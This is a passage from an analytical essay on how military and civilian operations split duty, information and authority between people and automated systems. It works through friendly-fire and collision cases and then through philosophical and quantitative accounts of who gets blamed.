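The Army and Navy divided the work between people and software differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that Army training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy training warned them that the equipment could fail.

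A Navy crew might not have spared the Tornado either. Under a 1991 passage in the Navy's own manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, sailors should send aircraft to look at a silent contact, because its IFF equipment may simply be faulty. If there is no time for that, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Patriot crew could not have made such a check, since it had only a minute and no aircraft to send.

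Human decisions did not always prevent mistaken attacks either. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Army's Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a contact that the system had wrongly identified. That person had the authority to stop the attack but little information with which to question the identification.

In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had intelligence warning of an attack that weekend. The people who misread the information were on board and already had the authority to use it, so moving authority elsewhere would have achieved little.

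On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members ejected and survived. Conservative Free Press' *Navy's Shocking Mistake*, a partisan account of Navy investigations released in late 2025, reports that the investigators considered the shootdown preventable. The ship's identification systems had degraded, the carrier group had trained together less than planned, and fatigue played a part. These details deserve some caution, but they fit the older cases, in which a crew under threat decided quickly with poor information.

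The comparison offers little evidence that one service's arrangement is safer than the other's. Patriot and Aegis faced different threats in different places, and a handful of shootdowns over several decades is a poor basis for ranking them. The comparison does show that the division of work was a choice, because the two services had very similar automation but gave people different amounts to do.

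### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, helicopters supporting a US special forces ground team attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, and Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* notes that Afghan officials gave a different death toll.

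No single organization ran the operation. An Army officer commanded the special forces team and decided whether to attack. An Air Force crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada flew the Predator drone that followed the vehicles, and Air Force analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the drone's video. Command posts in Afghanistan were supposed to provide the ground commander with analysis. The American and NATO missions in the country also had separate chains of command and rules of engagement, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of the geographer Derek Gregory's long study of the strike.

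At first, the Predator and an AC-130 gunship were both watching the vehicles. The gunship left at 05:34, and Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the Predator's pilot telling his crew, "so it's us." The ground force now relied mainly on the drone crew to watch the vehicles, although control of the drone had not changed hands. A service that keeps careful records of who is flying may overlook a change like this.

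The screeners reported seeing two children, but in Gregory's reading of the investigation file, the ground force heard about "two possible children". Adding "possible" may have seemed like ordinary caution about imperfect video, but a commander who already suspects an attack can discount a possible child far more easily than a child. The commander here could not tell that the doubt came from the relay and not from the people who had studied the video.

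The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) describes about three and a half hours of tracking, so lack of time was not the main problem. The officer on the ground could have called off the attack at any point, and investigators credited him with patience for letting the situation develop. He believed the vehicles were bringing insurgents to outflank his team, and the command posts had hours to question that belief. The Predator crew could not forbid the attack, but it could have told the officer plainly what the screeners had seen. The screeners had the best information about the children and depended on the crew to pass it on.

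Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also found that the command posts were working poorly and had failed to give the officer evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. The officer did not clearly understand who was in them or where they were going. The US Air Force (2010) described the same findings in a different order, with decisions by special operations forces and operations centres first and its own Predator crew last.

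General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. He also approved standard terminology for use under stress, which might clarify words like "possible", and a mobile team to assess and train command posts. He asked the Air Force for guidance on using remotely piloted aircraft and for a separate investigation of the crew. The units involved had to retrain in reporting civilian casualties because news of the deaths had taken about 12 hours to go up the chain of command. According to Stars and Stripes, the first report came from a surgeon.

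Some of this failure came from how duties were divided, because the screeners' warning had to go through a crew that saw the convoy differently. But most of the parties had sensible duties and carried them out badly. The command posts were responsible for analysing the situation and had hours to do it, and dividing the duties differently would not have improved their analysis.

### Sangin, April 2011

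Fourteen months later, a Predator killed two Americans, Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Navy medic Benjamin Rast, in Helmand province. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, which draws on the Pentagon's investigation, calls these the first known friendly-fire deaths from a drone attack.

Smith and Rast belonged to a platoon from a reserve battalion based in Houston. The Marine Corps had placed the platoon under the 2nd Reconnaissance Battalion, whose officers directed the fight from a base 12 miles away. An Air Force captain flew the drone from Nevada. An analyst in Indiana watched its video and typed messages to a mission intelligence coordinator in California, who was the analyst's link to the drone crew and was also supervising a trainee.

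| Local time on 6 April | What happened | What somebody did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 8:20 | The platoon reports gunfire and the base asks for air support | Lieutenant Christopher Huff, the platoon commander, believes his men are within 50 yards of the road, but some are over 200 yards away |
| 8:27 | The Predator arrives | |
| 8:41 | The pilot reports muzzle flashes from three figures, and 31 seconds later the base tells him to prepare to fire if he can confirm they are hostile | The pilot does not know that the analyst sees shots going west, away from the Marines on the road |
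| 8:41 to 8:49 | The analyst and the team in California disagree by text about the direction of fire | The analyst cannot hear the radio and does not know that a strike is close |
| 8:49 | The base authorizes the strike | Huff does not know that the building named as the target is next to his own men |

The analyst did not send a clear warning. He first wrote that the three figures were friendly, then told his readers to disregard that, then wrote that they were not friendly, and finally that he couldn't tell who they were. He stayed sure only about the direction of fire. The coordinator and the trainee thought he was wrong, asked him to check again and did not pass the message on.

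They were reasonably trying to establish which way the bullets were going. But the pilot could have used a much simpler message, that two people watching the same video disagreed about the direction, and it would have taken seconds to send. It might not have changed his mind, because he also thought the shots were going east. When he watched the recording afterwards, he was "completely confused" about how he had seen the opposite. At the time, three of the four people who had judged the direction of fire were wrong.

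The 2nd Reconnaissance Battalion had recently changed its procedures to prevent the "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts. The battalion was in gunfights almost every day, and a strike that arrives ten minutes late can lead to deaths, as a mistaken one can. The analysts said their training had already taught them not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women, children or evidence of a possible war crime.

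The investigator, Marine Colonel Randy Newman, put much of the responsibility on Huff, who could have stopped the strike until the drone fired the missile. He also criticized two sergeants who had sent wrong position reports, and said the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder. He concluded that miscommunication caused the deaths and that nobody had been culpably negligent or derelict.

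Huff had real authority, and keeping track of his men was his job. He told investigators that the shooting had mostly died down and that he felt in control of the situation. This was useful information for the officers at the base, who were deciding whether to fire. But he did not know about the analyst's doubts and relied on incorrect position reports, so he fails the earlier test for a proper transfer of duty, which requires information as well as power. A corporal in the squad found the right building on a map only after the warning that the missile would hit in 17 seconds.

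The newspaper reports no reprimands and no changes to the procedures, the two things a commander elsewhere would probably most want to know about.

### Accidents at sea

In November 2013, a target drone hit the Navy cruiser USS Chancellorsville off southern California. Claims Journal (2014) relayed the findings of a Navy report that the newspaper U-T San Diego had obtained under freedom of information law. The drone went through the hull, slightly injured two sailors and did $30 million of damage. Both the cruiser's crew and a control tower at the Point Mugu naval base could have responded to the drone.

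The investigators blamed human error and a faulty control system. They recommended administrative action against the captain and three of his crew for not doing enough to stop the drone, and found that the tower had also been slow to react. The published findings do not establish why the crew and the tower did not act sooner. Each may have left the job to the other, but people can also be slow for other reasons, such as disbelief that a target drone would really hit them.

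In summer 2025, the Navy had two accidents during tests of autonomous boats in California. On 23 June, according to DefenseScoop, an unmanned boat under tow overturned a support boat in a marina. Reuters reported that the towed boat had suddenly accelerated and thrown the support boat's captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. In July, an autonomous boat stalled during a separate test. While officials were trying to fix its software, another autonomous boat hit its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water.

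Several organisations were involved in these tests. BlackSea Technologies built the boat under tow and the one that was moving in July. Its competitor Saronic built the stalled boat. L3Harris, a defence contractor, supplied software that controlled some of the boats. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had acquired technology for the tests, which the Navy ran.

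In July, officials knew that one boat had stopped before the other hit it. It is not publicly known who could have ordered every boat to stop at that moment, or whether the order would have reached the second boat in time. For the June accident, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that an "inadvertent command" had started the towed boat's engine. If so, whoever prepared the tow could probably have prevented the accident by making sure the engine would not respond to commands. It is unclear who prepared the tow, or whether the person sending commands knew about it.

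One unnamed person told Reuters that both accidents came from human error combined with software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the onboard systems and the outside autonomous software. This is plausible, since two companies' products have to interpret commands the same way, but it is one person's account. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million, and L3Harris defended the safety of its product. The pause suggests that someone was worried about the software, but it isn't a finding of fault.

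A few months later, in December 2025, the Navy set up one office to bring together 47 separate programs for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). The article does not connect the new office with the accidents. It describes a report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, called for specific officials to have clearly defined roles in developing these systems. Such roles are useful for buying boats, but they don't determine who can stop a boat.

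In July 2026, Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reported that US forces had used three of Saronic's Corsairs to strike a naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in combat. BlackSea's boats took part in a live-fire exercise the same month. Successful missions are some evidence that the boats had improved, but they show little about how the Navy divides responsibility when a boat stalls.

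A civilian accident has a much clearer official explanation. On 10 August 2024, an uncrewed research boat collided with a motor yacht on Lake Erie, and one person suffered a minor injury. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) summarizes the investigation. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) owned and operated the research boat. Its pilot, who was ashore, had set it to hold its position and return by itself if it drifted more than 150 feet, and he was passively monitoring it.

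The software checked the research boat's distance from a point, but the danger came from other boats. The research boat was nearly 16 feet long, but only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, and yachts in the area were unlikely to detect it electronically. The pilot had the authority to move it, but the NTSB found this level of monitoring insufficient in an area pleasure boats often used.

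In October 2026, the NTSB recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to a boat's actual level of autonomy, location and operating mode. It also asked the manufacturer to make the boat easier to detect, and the Coast Guard to set national standards. No second unit was involved, and no contractor was watching the data. A single organization can also leave a limit without anyone actively checking it, by giving someone the wrong job.

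### Which failures were about allocation

One way to sort these cases is to imagine the same people, training and equipment, with only duty, information and authority distributed differently. If the accident would then have been much less likely, the original distribution was part of the cause.

| Case | Allocation | Equipment | Training or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No clear duty to check IFF in flight, and return procedures that ignored the Patriot batteries | Faulty IFF with no warning, and overly broad missile criteria | Crew trained to fire early and not to spot false alarms |
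| F/A-18, 2003 | Not established | Displays and software poorly suited to the mission | Protocols and operating philosophy poorly suited to it |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Screeners' warning depended on the Predator crew | Not a main finding | Crew played down doubts, and command posts did not analyse them |
| Sangin, 2011 | Analyst could not hear the radio, and procedures discouraged comments | Blurry pictures | Wrong position reports and misread muzzle flashes |
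| Chancellorsville, 2013 | Unclear | Faulty control system | Slow reactions aboard and ashore |
| California, 2025 | Unknown | Software failures, according to one source | Human error, according to the same source |
| Lake Erie, 2024 | Passive monitoring where the boat needed more | Boat hard to see or detect | Not a main finding |

The columns overlap. The Patriot battery's missing communications equipment could count as an equipment failure or as a decision, because somebody decided that the battery should operate without it. The analysts at Sangin kept quiet partly because of their training, which in effect determined who could interrupt a strike.

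Poor allocation of responsibility between units was never the only failure in these cases. It was clearly important for the Tornado and at Sangin, and the NTSB's finding about monitoring on Lake Erie amounts to a finding of poor allocation. At Uruzgan it made a failure of judgement harder to correct. It had little to do with the Vincennes, or with the MQ-9A lost in the Mediterranean, where a coupling failed. Anyone who has just learned to look for gaps between units will probably see them everywhere, even in accidents caused by a broken part.

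These failures also call for different remedies. A radio would have let the Indiana analyst know that a strike was close, but it would not have improved the pilot's view of the muzzle flashes. Better video might have helped the pilot, but the officers at the base would still have had the wrong positions for the platoon.

### Why the cases give no rate

Crash boards do not count the changeovers that went well, and investigators rarely study strikes that a screener's warning prevented. Nobody can therefore use these cases to estimate how often divided responsibility causes or prevents harm.

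Even a pattern across many accidents could mislead. Suppose that 20 drone strikes went wrong, and all of them used analysts at a separate base. If every other strike in the period did too, the pattern would not show whether the arrangement was dangerous. Finding out would require comparing how often strikes went wrong with and without it.

The Patriot figures are the closest thing here to a rate. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000, but many of those aircraft probably never flew near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was probably higher. The figures also don't separate batteries with full communications from those without, so they can't show how much the missing communications links mattered. For drones, Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites a study that compared civilian harm from drones with harm from crewed aircraft. Even a good comparison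 would not isolate the effect of splitting the work among several bases, because the aircraft also differ in their weapons, sensors and missions.

The failures that become public are not a fair sample of all failures either. The Uruzgan strike killed enough civilians that the Afghan president got involved. One newspaper obtained the Sangin file, another used freedom of information law to get the Chancellorsville report, and Reuters had a video of the boats colliding. The public may never hear about a test that ends with a scraped hull and no camera nearby.

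Investigators also know that the convoy held civilians, so the message about children stands out to them from hours of radio and text traffic. The crew had to judge it among many other messages, without knowing who was in the vehicles. A fair test of the arrangement would need records from ordinary missions showing what the analysts warned about, whether the warning reached the person deciding, and whether it was right.

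## Who gets the blame, and why?

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Department of Defense produced a 153-page investigation report. In *Machine Failing*, Ding counts more than 70 references in it to the ship's captain, Will Rogers III, and none to RCA, the company that developed the Aegis system. Rogers commanded the ship that fired, so any report would have discussed him at length. But a company is unlikely to feel much pressure to change if an investigation never mentions it. Blame therefore affects safety as well as fairness, because it influences what people fix.

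### Many hands

In a large organization, so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) rejected the two usual answers, which are to hold either the people at the top or the whole organization responsible. He preferred personal responsibility, under which people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

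By that standard, almost everyone involved in the hypothetical patrol boat's collision has an excuse. The technician may not have known how rough the strait gets, the analyst emailed the office her orders specified, and nobody had told B's commander anything.

Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) makes these excuses harder to use. He recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused the collision, but somebody let an untested update go to sea. He also limits the excuse of ignorance, because competent officials should expect common kinds of failure even if they cannot predict the details. Squadron A's commander could not have foreseen this particular email, but he should have expected that a warning would eventually arrive while the office was shut.

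Even so, the individual faults may add up to much less than the harm. Filing a note and emailing a closed office are small lapses, but the collision injured two men. Thompson proposes an independent inquiry to separate individual mistakes from defects in the organization. Named people are then assigned to watch for such defects and correct them, so that if they neglect that job, it will be clear whom to blame next time. Thompson admits that this involves even more people. It also does little for the injured fishermen, who want to know who was at fault this time.

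### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on one person, even when many people contributed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

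One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the managers had known about trouble with a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

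Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, control passed from the automation to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

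Elish's explanation of how this happens applies well to unmanned systems. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. Suppose squadron A's contract requires company D's software to sound an alarm ten seconds before it gives up control. At 20 knots, the boat covers about 100 metres in that time. The software would meet the contract even if no sailor could work out what was happening that quickly.

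Elish also describes a case where the manufacturer took the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to appear mainly right after a highly publicized accident. The patrol boat's operator might escape blame, as the technicians did, because her console showed nothing wrong with the radar.

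The concept is useful, but Elish illustrates it with a few well-known cases and does not estimate how often it happens. It can also be hard to judge how little control the human had. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the car's software had failed to recognize her and Uber had disabled its built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. But the NTSB found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame.

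Devitt (2022) expects something similar in war. She writes that militaries risk "cooking" their good apples by putting them in systems that push them to comply with an algorithm. In her account, people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. She predicts society will punish operators while the people who build, deploy and maintain these systems face little accountability. The aftermath of the Uruzgan strike only partly fits this prediction, because senior leaders also received reprimands.

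### Whether the chain of command is enough

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine, and concluded that nobody could fairly take the blame. On his view, the machine would act too independently for anyone else to answer for its choices, but it could not itself deserve punishment.

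A common reply is that armed forces already know how to divide responsibility for what others do. Each level of the hierarchy makes some decisions and limits what the level below may do. Responsibility can be assigned according to those decisions, even if the lowest level is a machine.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman develops this reply with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of an Iraqi girl and killed her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his leaders left him on duty. Schieman argues that their negligence does not reduce Green's guilt, but that they share some of the blame for giving a soldier's job to someone they had reason to think was unfit. A machine cannot be guilty, so the people who deploy it have a heavier duty to understand its limits. Schieman finds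 it worrying that so many people could share the blame for wrongful killing by machines.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn also argue in *Lethal Military Robots* that commanders typically remain responsible when robots kill wrongly. They then consider the people who make the robots and those who control them remotely. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further, arguing that the technology can make accountability clearer because it leaves records. A good log would show when the analyst's email reached squadron A and when company D's update was installed, but it might only confirm that everyone had followed their orders.

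Blame can also move upward by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose a "blank check", in which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous system does, even if nothing else causally links that person to its actions. An admiral who signed one for the patrol boat would have good reason to ask about its software first. But if the answers were wrong or incomplete, he would take the blame for something he could not have prevented. Everyone below him might also become less careful.

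The hierarchical reply is persuasive within one unit. If B's commander has reason to doubt the boat and sends it out anyway, he deserves blame, whether or not software was steering. The reply is much weaker between units. The lowest commander with authority over A, B and C may be an admiral with hundreds of vessels, who could not reasonably check where one analyst sends her emails. Company D is outside the chain of command.

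### How much of the outcome was the operator's

Douer and Meyer, two researchers at Tel Aviv University, tried to calculate how much an operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's causal responsibility as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

- Z is the action that the human and the software together produce, such as turning or holding course.
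- Y₁ to Yₘ are the software's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures in bits how uncertain the action is. It equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible action.
- The top line is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the software measured, concluded and selected.

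In the model, that remaining uncertainty can come only from the human, so the ratio is the human's share. This share is 0 if the software's output completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the software. If the operator receives only one recommendation, Y, the formula becomes H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z).

Suppose the patrol boat's software classifies each radar echo as a vessel or a wave, and the boat turns only if the operator decides the echo is a vessel. Half the echoes are vessels, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The software alone would be right about 84% of the time, and the operator alone, using a camera, about 69%. In the model's terms, the software is twice as sensitive as she is.

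The operator knows how good the software is, so she overrides it only when the camera gives strong evidence against it. She does this about 320 times in 10,000 echoes. The override is an improvement in 193 of those cases and a mistake in 127, so the number of correct decisions rises from 8,413 to 8,479.

The boat turns for half the echoes, so H(Z) is 1 bit. She follows the recommendation 96.8% of the time, so:

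H(Z | Y) = −0.968 log₂ 0.968 − 0.032 log₂ 0.032 ≈ 0.20 bits

Her share is therefore 0.20 ÷ 1, or about 20%, although she has the final say on every echo. Douer and Meyer use the example of an autonomous weapon that needs human approval to fire, and similarly conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human contributes much.

The share changes quickly with the number of overrides. These figures assume that she is equally likely to override either recommendation:

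| Recommendations overridden | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 3.2% | 20% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show that the formula doesn't measure how good her decisions are. If she tosses a coin and ignores the software, her share is 100%. If she always does the opposite of what it recommends, her share is 0%, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the action. The theoretical version assumes a rational operator, which rules out these odd results, but an analyst applying the formula to a real crew's records would have to watch for them.

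Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. Their basic model assumes that the system behaves the same way over time and that the operator knows how capable the software is. Company D's update would break both assumptions. The model also leaves out timing, and their example leaves out fatigue and stress.

The result is an average over many future cases, so it cannot be used to decide who was responsible for one collision. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model that gives each person a responsibility score of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's action would have made a difference. If either the operator or B's commander could have stopped the boat alone, and neither did, N is 0 and each gets a score of 1. If stopping it required both of them, N is 1 and each gets one half. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so they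 are not shares of a fixed amount of blame.

For a lent boat, ResQu's most serious limitation is that it covers only one human and one machine. In the example, the other 80% belongs to software, which cannot be held accountable. The formula has no separate term for the people who wrote the software, installed the update or chose the thresholds, and it leaves out Centre C's analyst entirely.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in laboratory experiments. It compared the share of responsibility a rational person would have, the share participants actually had, judging by their behaviour, and the share they felt they had. The three mostly matched, except when participants were poor at the task but had a very good system to help them. These participants relied on the system too little and took on more responsibility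 than they should have.

Other people may judge an operator's responsibility less accurately. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to a common fault in the control room of a dairy factory. The automation was so much better than the operator that the best choice was always to follow it. The operator's calculated share of responsibility was therefore zero, but managers and other observers gave the operator much more. This fits Elish's account well, though it covers only one type of fault in one factory. The calculated share is also zero only for an operator who behaves sensibly, not for one who ignores an alarm.

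### Blaming the software or the supplier

People will also blame a machine. In an experiment in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), participants read about harm involving an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised or completely autonomous. They wanted to punish the machines, even though they did not think punishment would deter the machines or achieve retribution.

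*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people read about a technology firm whose AI system had rejected a job applicant, then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the firm deserved. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much they blamed any of the three. Across the three studies, unfairness and harm increased blame for developers and users but had little or no effect on blame for the AI, which depended on whether participants thought blaming a machine made sense.

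*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about a bank-account hack involving a human user and an AI system. It asked separately who caused the loss, who deserved blame, who could have foreseen it, and how likely the loss would have been without each party. Those distinctions would be useful in a military experiment. B's commander, for example, helped cause the collision by sending the boat out, but he had little chance of foreseeing it.

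These experiments can't show who would get the blame after a real military accident, because none of them involved a weapon, a chain of command or an enemy. Participants who would blame a firm for its hiring software might excuse a sailor who was following orders, or judge her more harshly because lives were at stake.

Blaming the algorithm can also end an inquiry too early. Elish writes about "drone operations", not just "drones", to keep attention on the people who maintain, operate and authorize them. Investigators can ask those people why nobody tested the patrol boat's software in high waves.

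Blaming a supplier is fair if it concealed a defect, but the customer may have contributed to the problem too. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army Research Laboratory began the Patriot Vigilance Project to study the operators' discipline and alertness. According to Ding, the reviewers went on to examine 20 years of Patriot's development and warned against blaming operators too much. Some of the trouble came from the original concept, which had become expensive to change. Raytheon had built the system, but earlier in its development the Army had gone ahead with production even though tests had found major problems.

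### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, near the Strait of Malacca, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to the left and hit the oil tanker Alnic MC, killing ten sailors. The destroyer had a full crew and its captain aboard, so it should have been much easier to say who was in control than it was with the patrol boat.

About an hour earlier, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had put the ship's bridge system into backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards and let different stations take over the steering. Ding writes that Sanchez had become used to this mode, partly because he had not understood some of the automated functions during sea trials.

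According to the NTSB, Sanchez then ordered one sailor to keep steering while another took over the throttles at a nearby console. The steering moved to the second console too, but nobody noticed, so the second sailor had control that no one had knowingly offered or accepted. The first sailor reported that he had lost steering. When the crew tried to slow down, only one of the two propellers slowed at first, which turned the ship further left.

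The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, and Sanchez later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also removed the commander of the Seventh Fleet after several accidents in the region that year. Ding writes that the organizations and officials responsible for the software did not face similar consequences.

The NTSB instead put most of the emphasis on the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which it gave as the probable cause. That lack of oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision." The crew was also badly fatigued.

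Ding traces the problem further back, to the Navy's 2008 contract with Northrop Grumman for the bridge system. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident and ignored fault messages because the display was hard to read. The Navy surveyed crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019, the Navy announced it would simplify the screens and add physical throttles.

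Elish's account partly fits this case. In its report on the crash, the Navy blamed the crew and found that the software had worked as designed, much as regulators can find an autopilot faultless. But Sanchez had more control than the typical operator Elish describes, because he had chosen the backup mode and ordered the change of stations.

The chain of command also worked quite well in holding a captain responsible for his ship and a fleet commander for his fleet, but it did not reach the people who had bought and designed the console. Thompson's problem of many hands may help explain why. By 2017, officials and engineers had been making decisions about the console for nine years, and it could have been hard to pick out one who deserved to lose his job.

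The ResQu formula would be misleading here. In backup mode, the software was mostly passing on the crew's commands rather than recommending any, so the formula would assign the humans nearly all the causal responsibility. It cannot account for the confusing screen that made their mistakes more likely.

Ding may overstate the software's role in the collision. Other crews used the same bridge system without a fatal collision, so better training and rest might have been enough to prevent this one. Still, punishing Sanchez was easier to defend than leaving the console unchanged, because his replacement would have had to use it too.

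### Two kinds of investigation

A captain who expects a court-martial has good reason to say little about his own mistakes. The US military therefore runs separate investigations of serious aircraft accidents, one to find the causes and one to collect evidence for other purposes.

| Inquiry | Main question | What happens to testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | How can the service prevent another accident? | Investigators can promise confidentiality, and commanders may not use those statements for discipline |
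| Accident or command investigation | What happened, and what should the service tell the public, claimants and commanders? | Witnesses may testify under oath, and the evidence can support discipline or claims |
| Court-martial | Did this person commit an offence? | Prosecutors must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt |

A safety inquiry can act on less evidence than a disciplinary one. The manufacturer of the Reaper lost in the Mediterranean suspected a worn retaining ring. That suspicion was reason enough to inspect other aircraft, but it would have been a poor reason to punish a mechanic. The Air Force's published Reaper reports come from accident boards, not confidential safety investigations, so witnesses may have been more guarded than they would be if their statements were confidential. The NTSB publishes its findings, but federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for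 damages.

Fear of blame can also stop people from reporting problems before an accident. Suppose the detachment notices 40 late radar contacts a month and reports 24 of them. B's commander then reprimands a sailor for a slow response, and the crew starts reporting only four a month. The radar now looks much better in B's records, although it hasn't changed.

Fear may also make people report too much. After a reprimand, centre C's analyst might email every office about every odd reading so that nobody can later say she kept quiet. The email that matters would then be much easier to miss.

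How much the fear of blame reduces reporting is hard to measure, because nobody has a list of unreported incidents. American civil aviation offers people some protection to encourage them to report. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and the regulator often waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly.

### When nobody has to answer

An inquiry that avoids naming anyone can damage safety too. Thompson criticizes the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for this. Its members said their aim was not "to assign individual blame", and one of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. Thompson finds this choice politically understandable but thinks it weakened the recommendations. The commission complained in its report that "information was not shared" but did not identify who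 had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs to redesign.

The same sentence would be almost useless after the patrol boat's collision. A useful report would have to identify who sent the warning and who should have read it, and explain why it never reached B's commander. Investigators can name the analyst's role without punishing her. Thompson wants them to establish who did what, even if they then excuse everyone.

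He also argues that accountability gives people a reason to take care, and the Predator B crash near Nogales suggests how its absence might matter. Someone who had to explain each of the earlier console lockups to a superior would have had a strong incentive to find out why they kept happening. The investigation does not prove that this would have prevented the crash, but it would have taken little effort to try.

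A service has to protect people who report honest mistakes and still discipline the careless ones. The definitions Devitt uses can separate the two. Reckless people foresee a harm and do nothing to prevent it, while negligent people fail to consider a probable harm. If squadron A's technician read company D's warning about high waves, knew where the boat was going and loaded the update anyway, he was reckless. If he didn't read it, he was probably negligent, unless the squadron had never told him to read such notes.

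These distinctions depend on what the technician knew, and he may be the only person who can say. He has the most reason to tell the truth to a safety investigator who has promised him confidentiality, but then his commander cannot use what he says to decide whether to punish him.

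## Whom does the law hold responsible?

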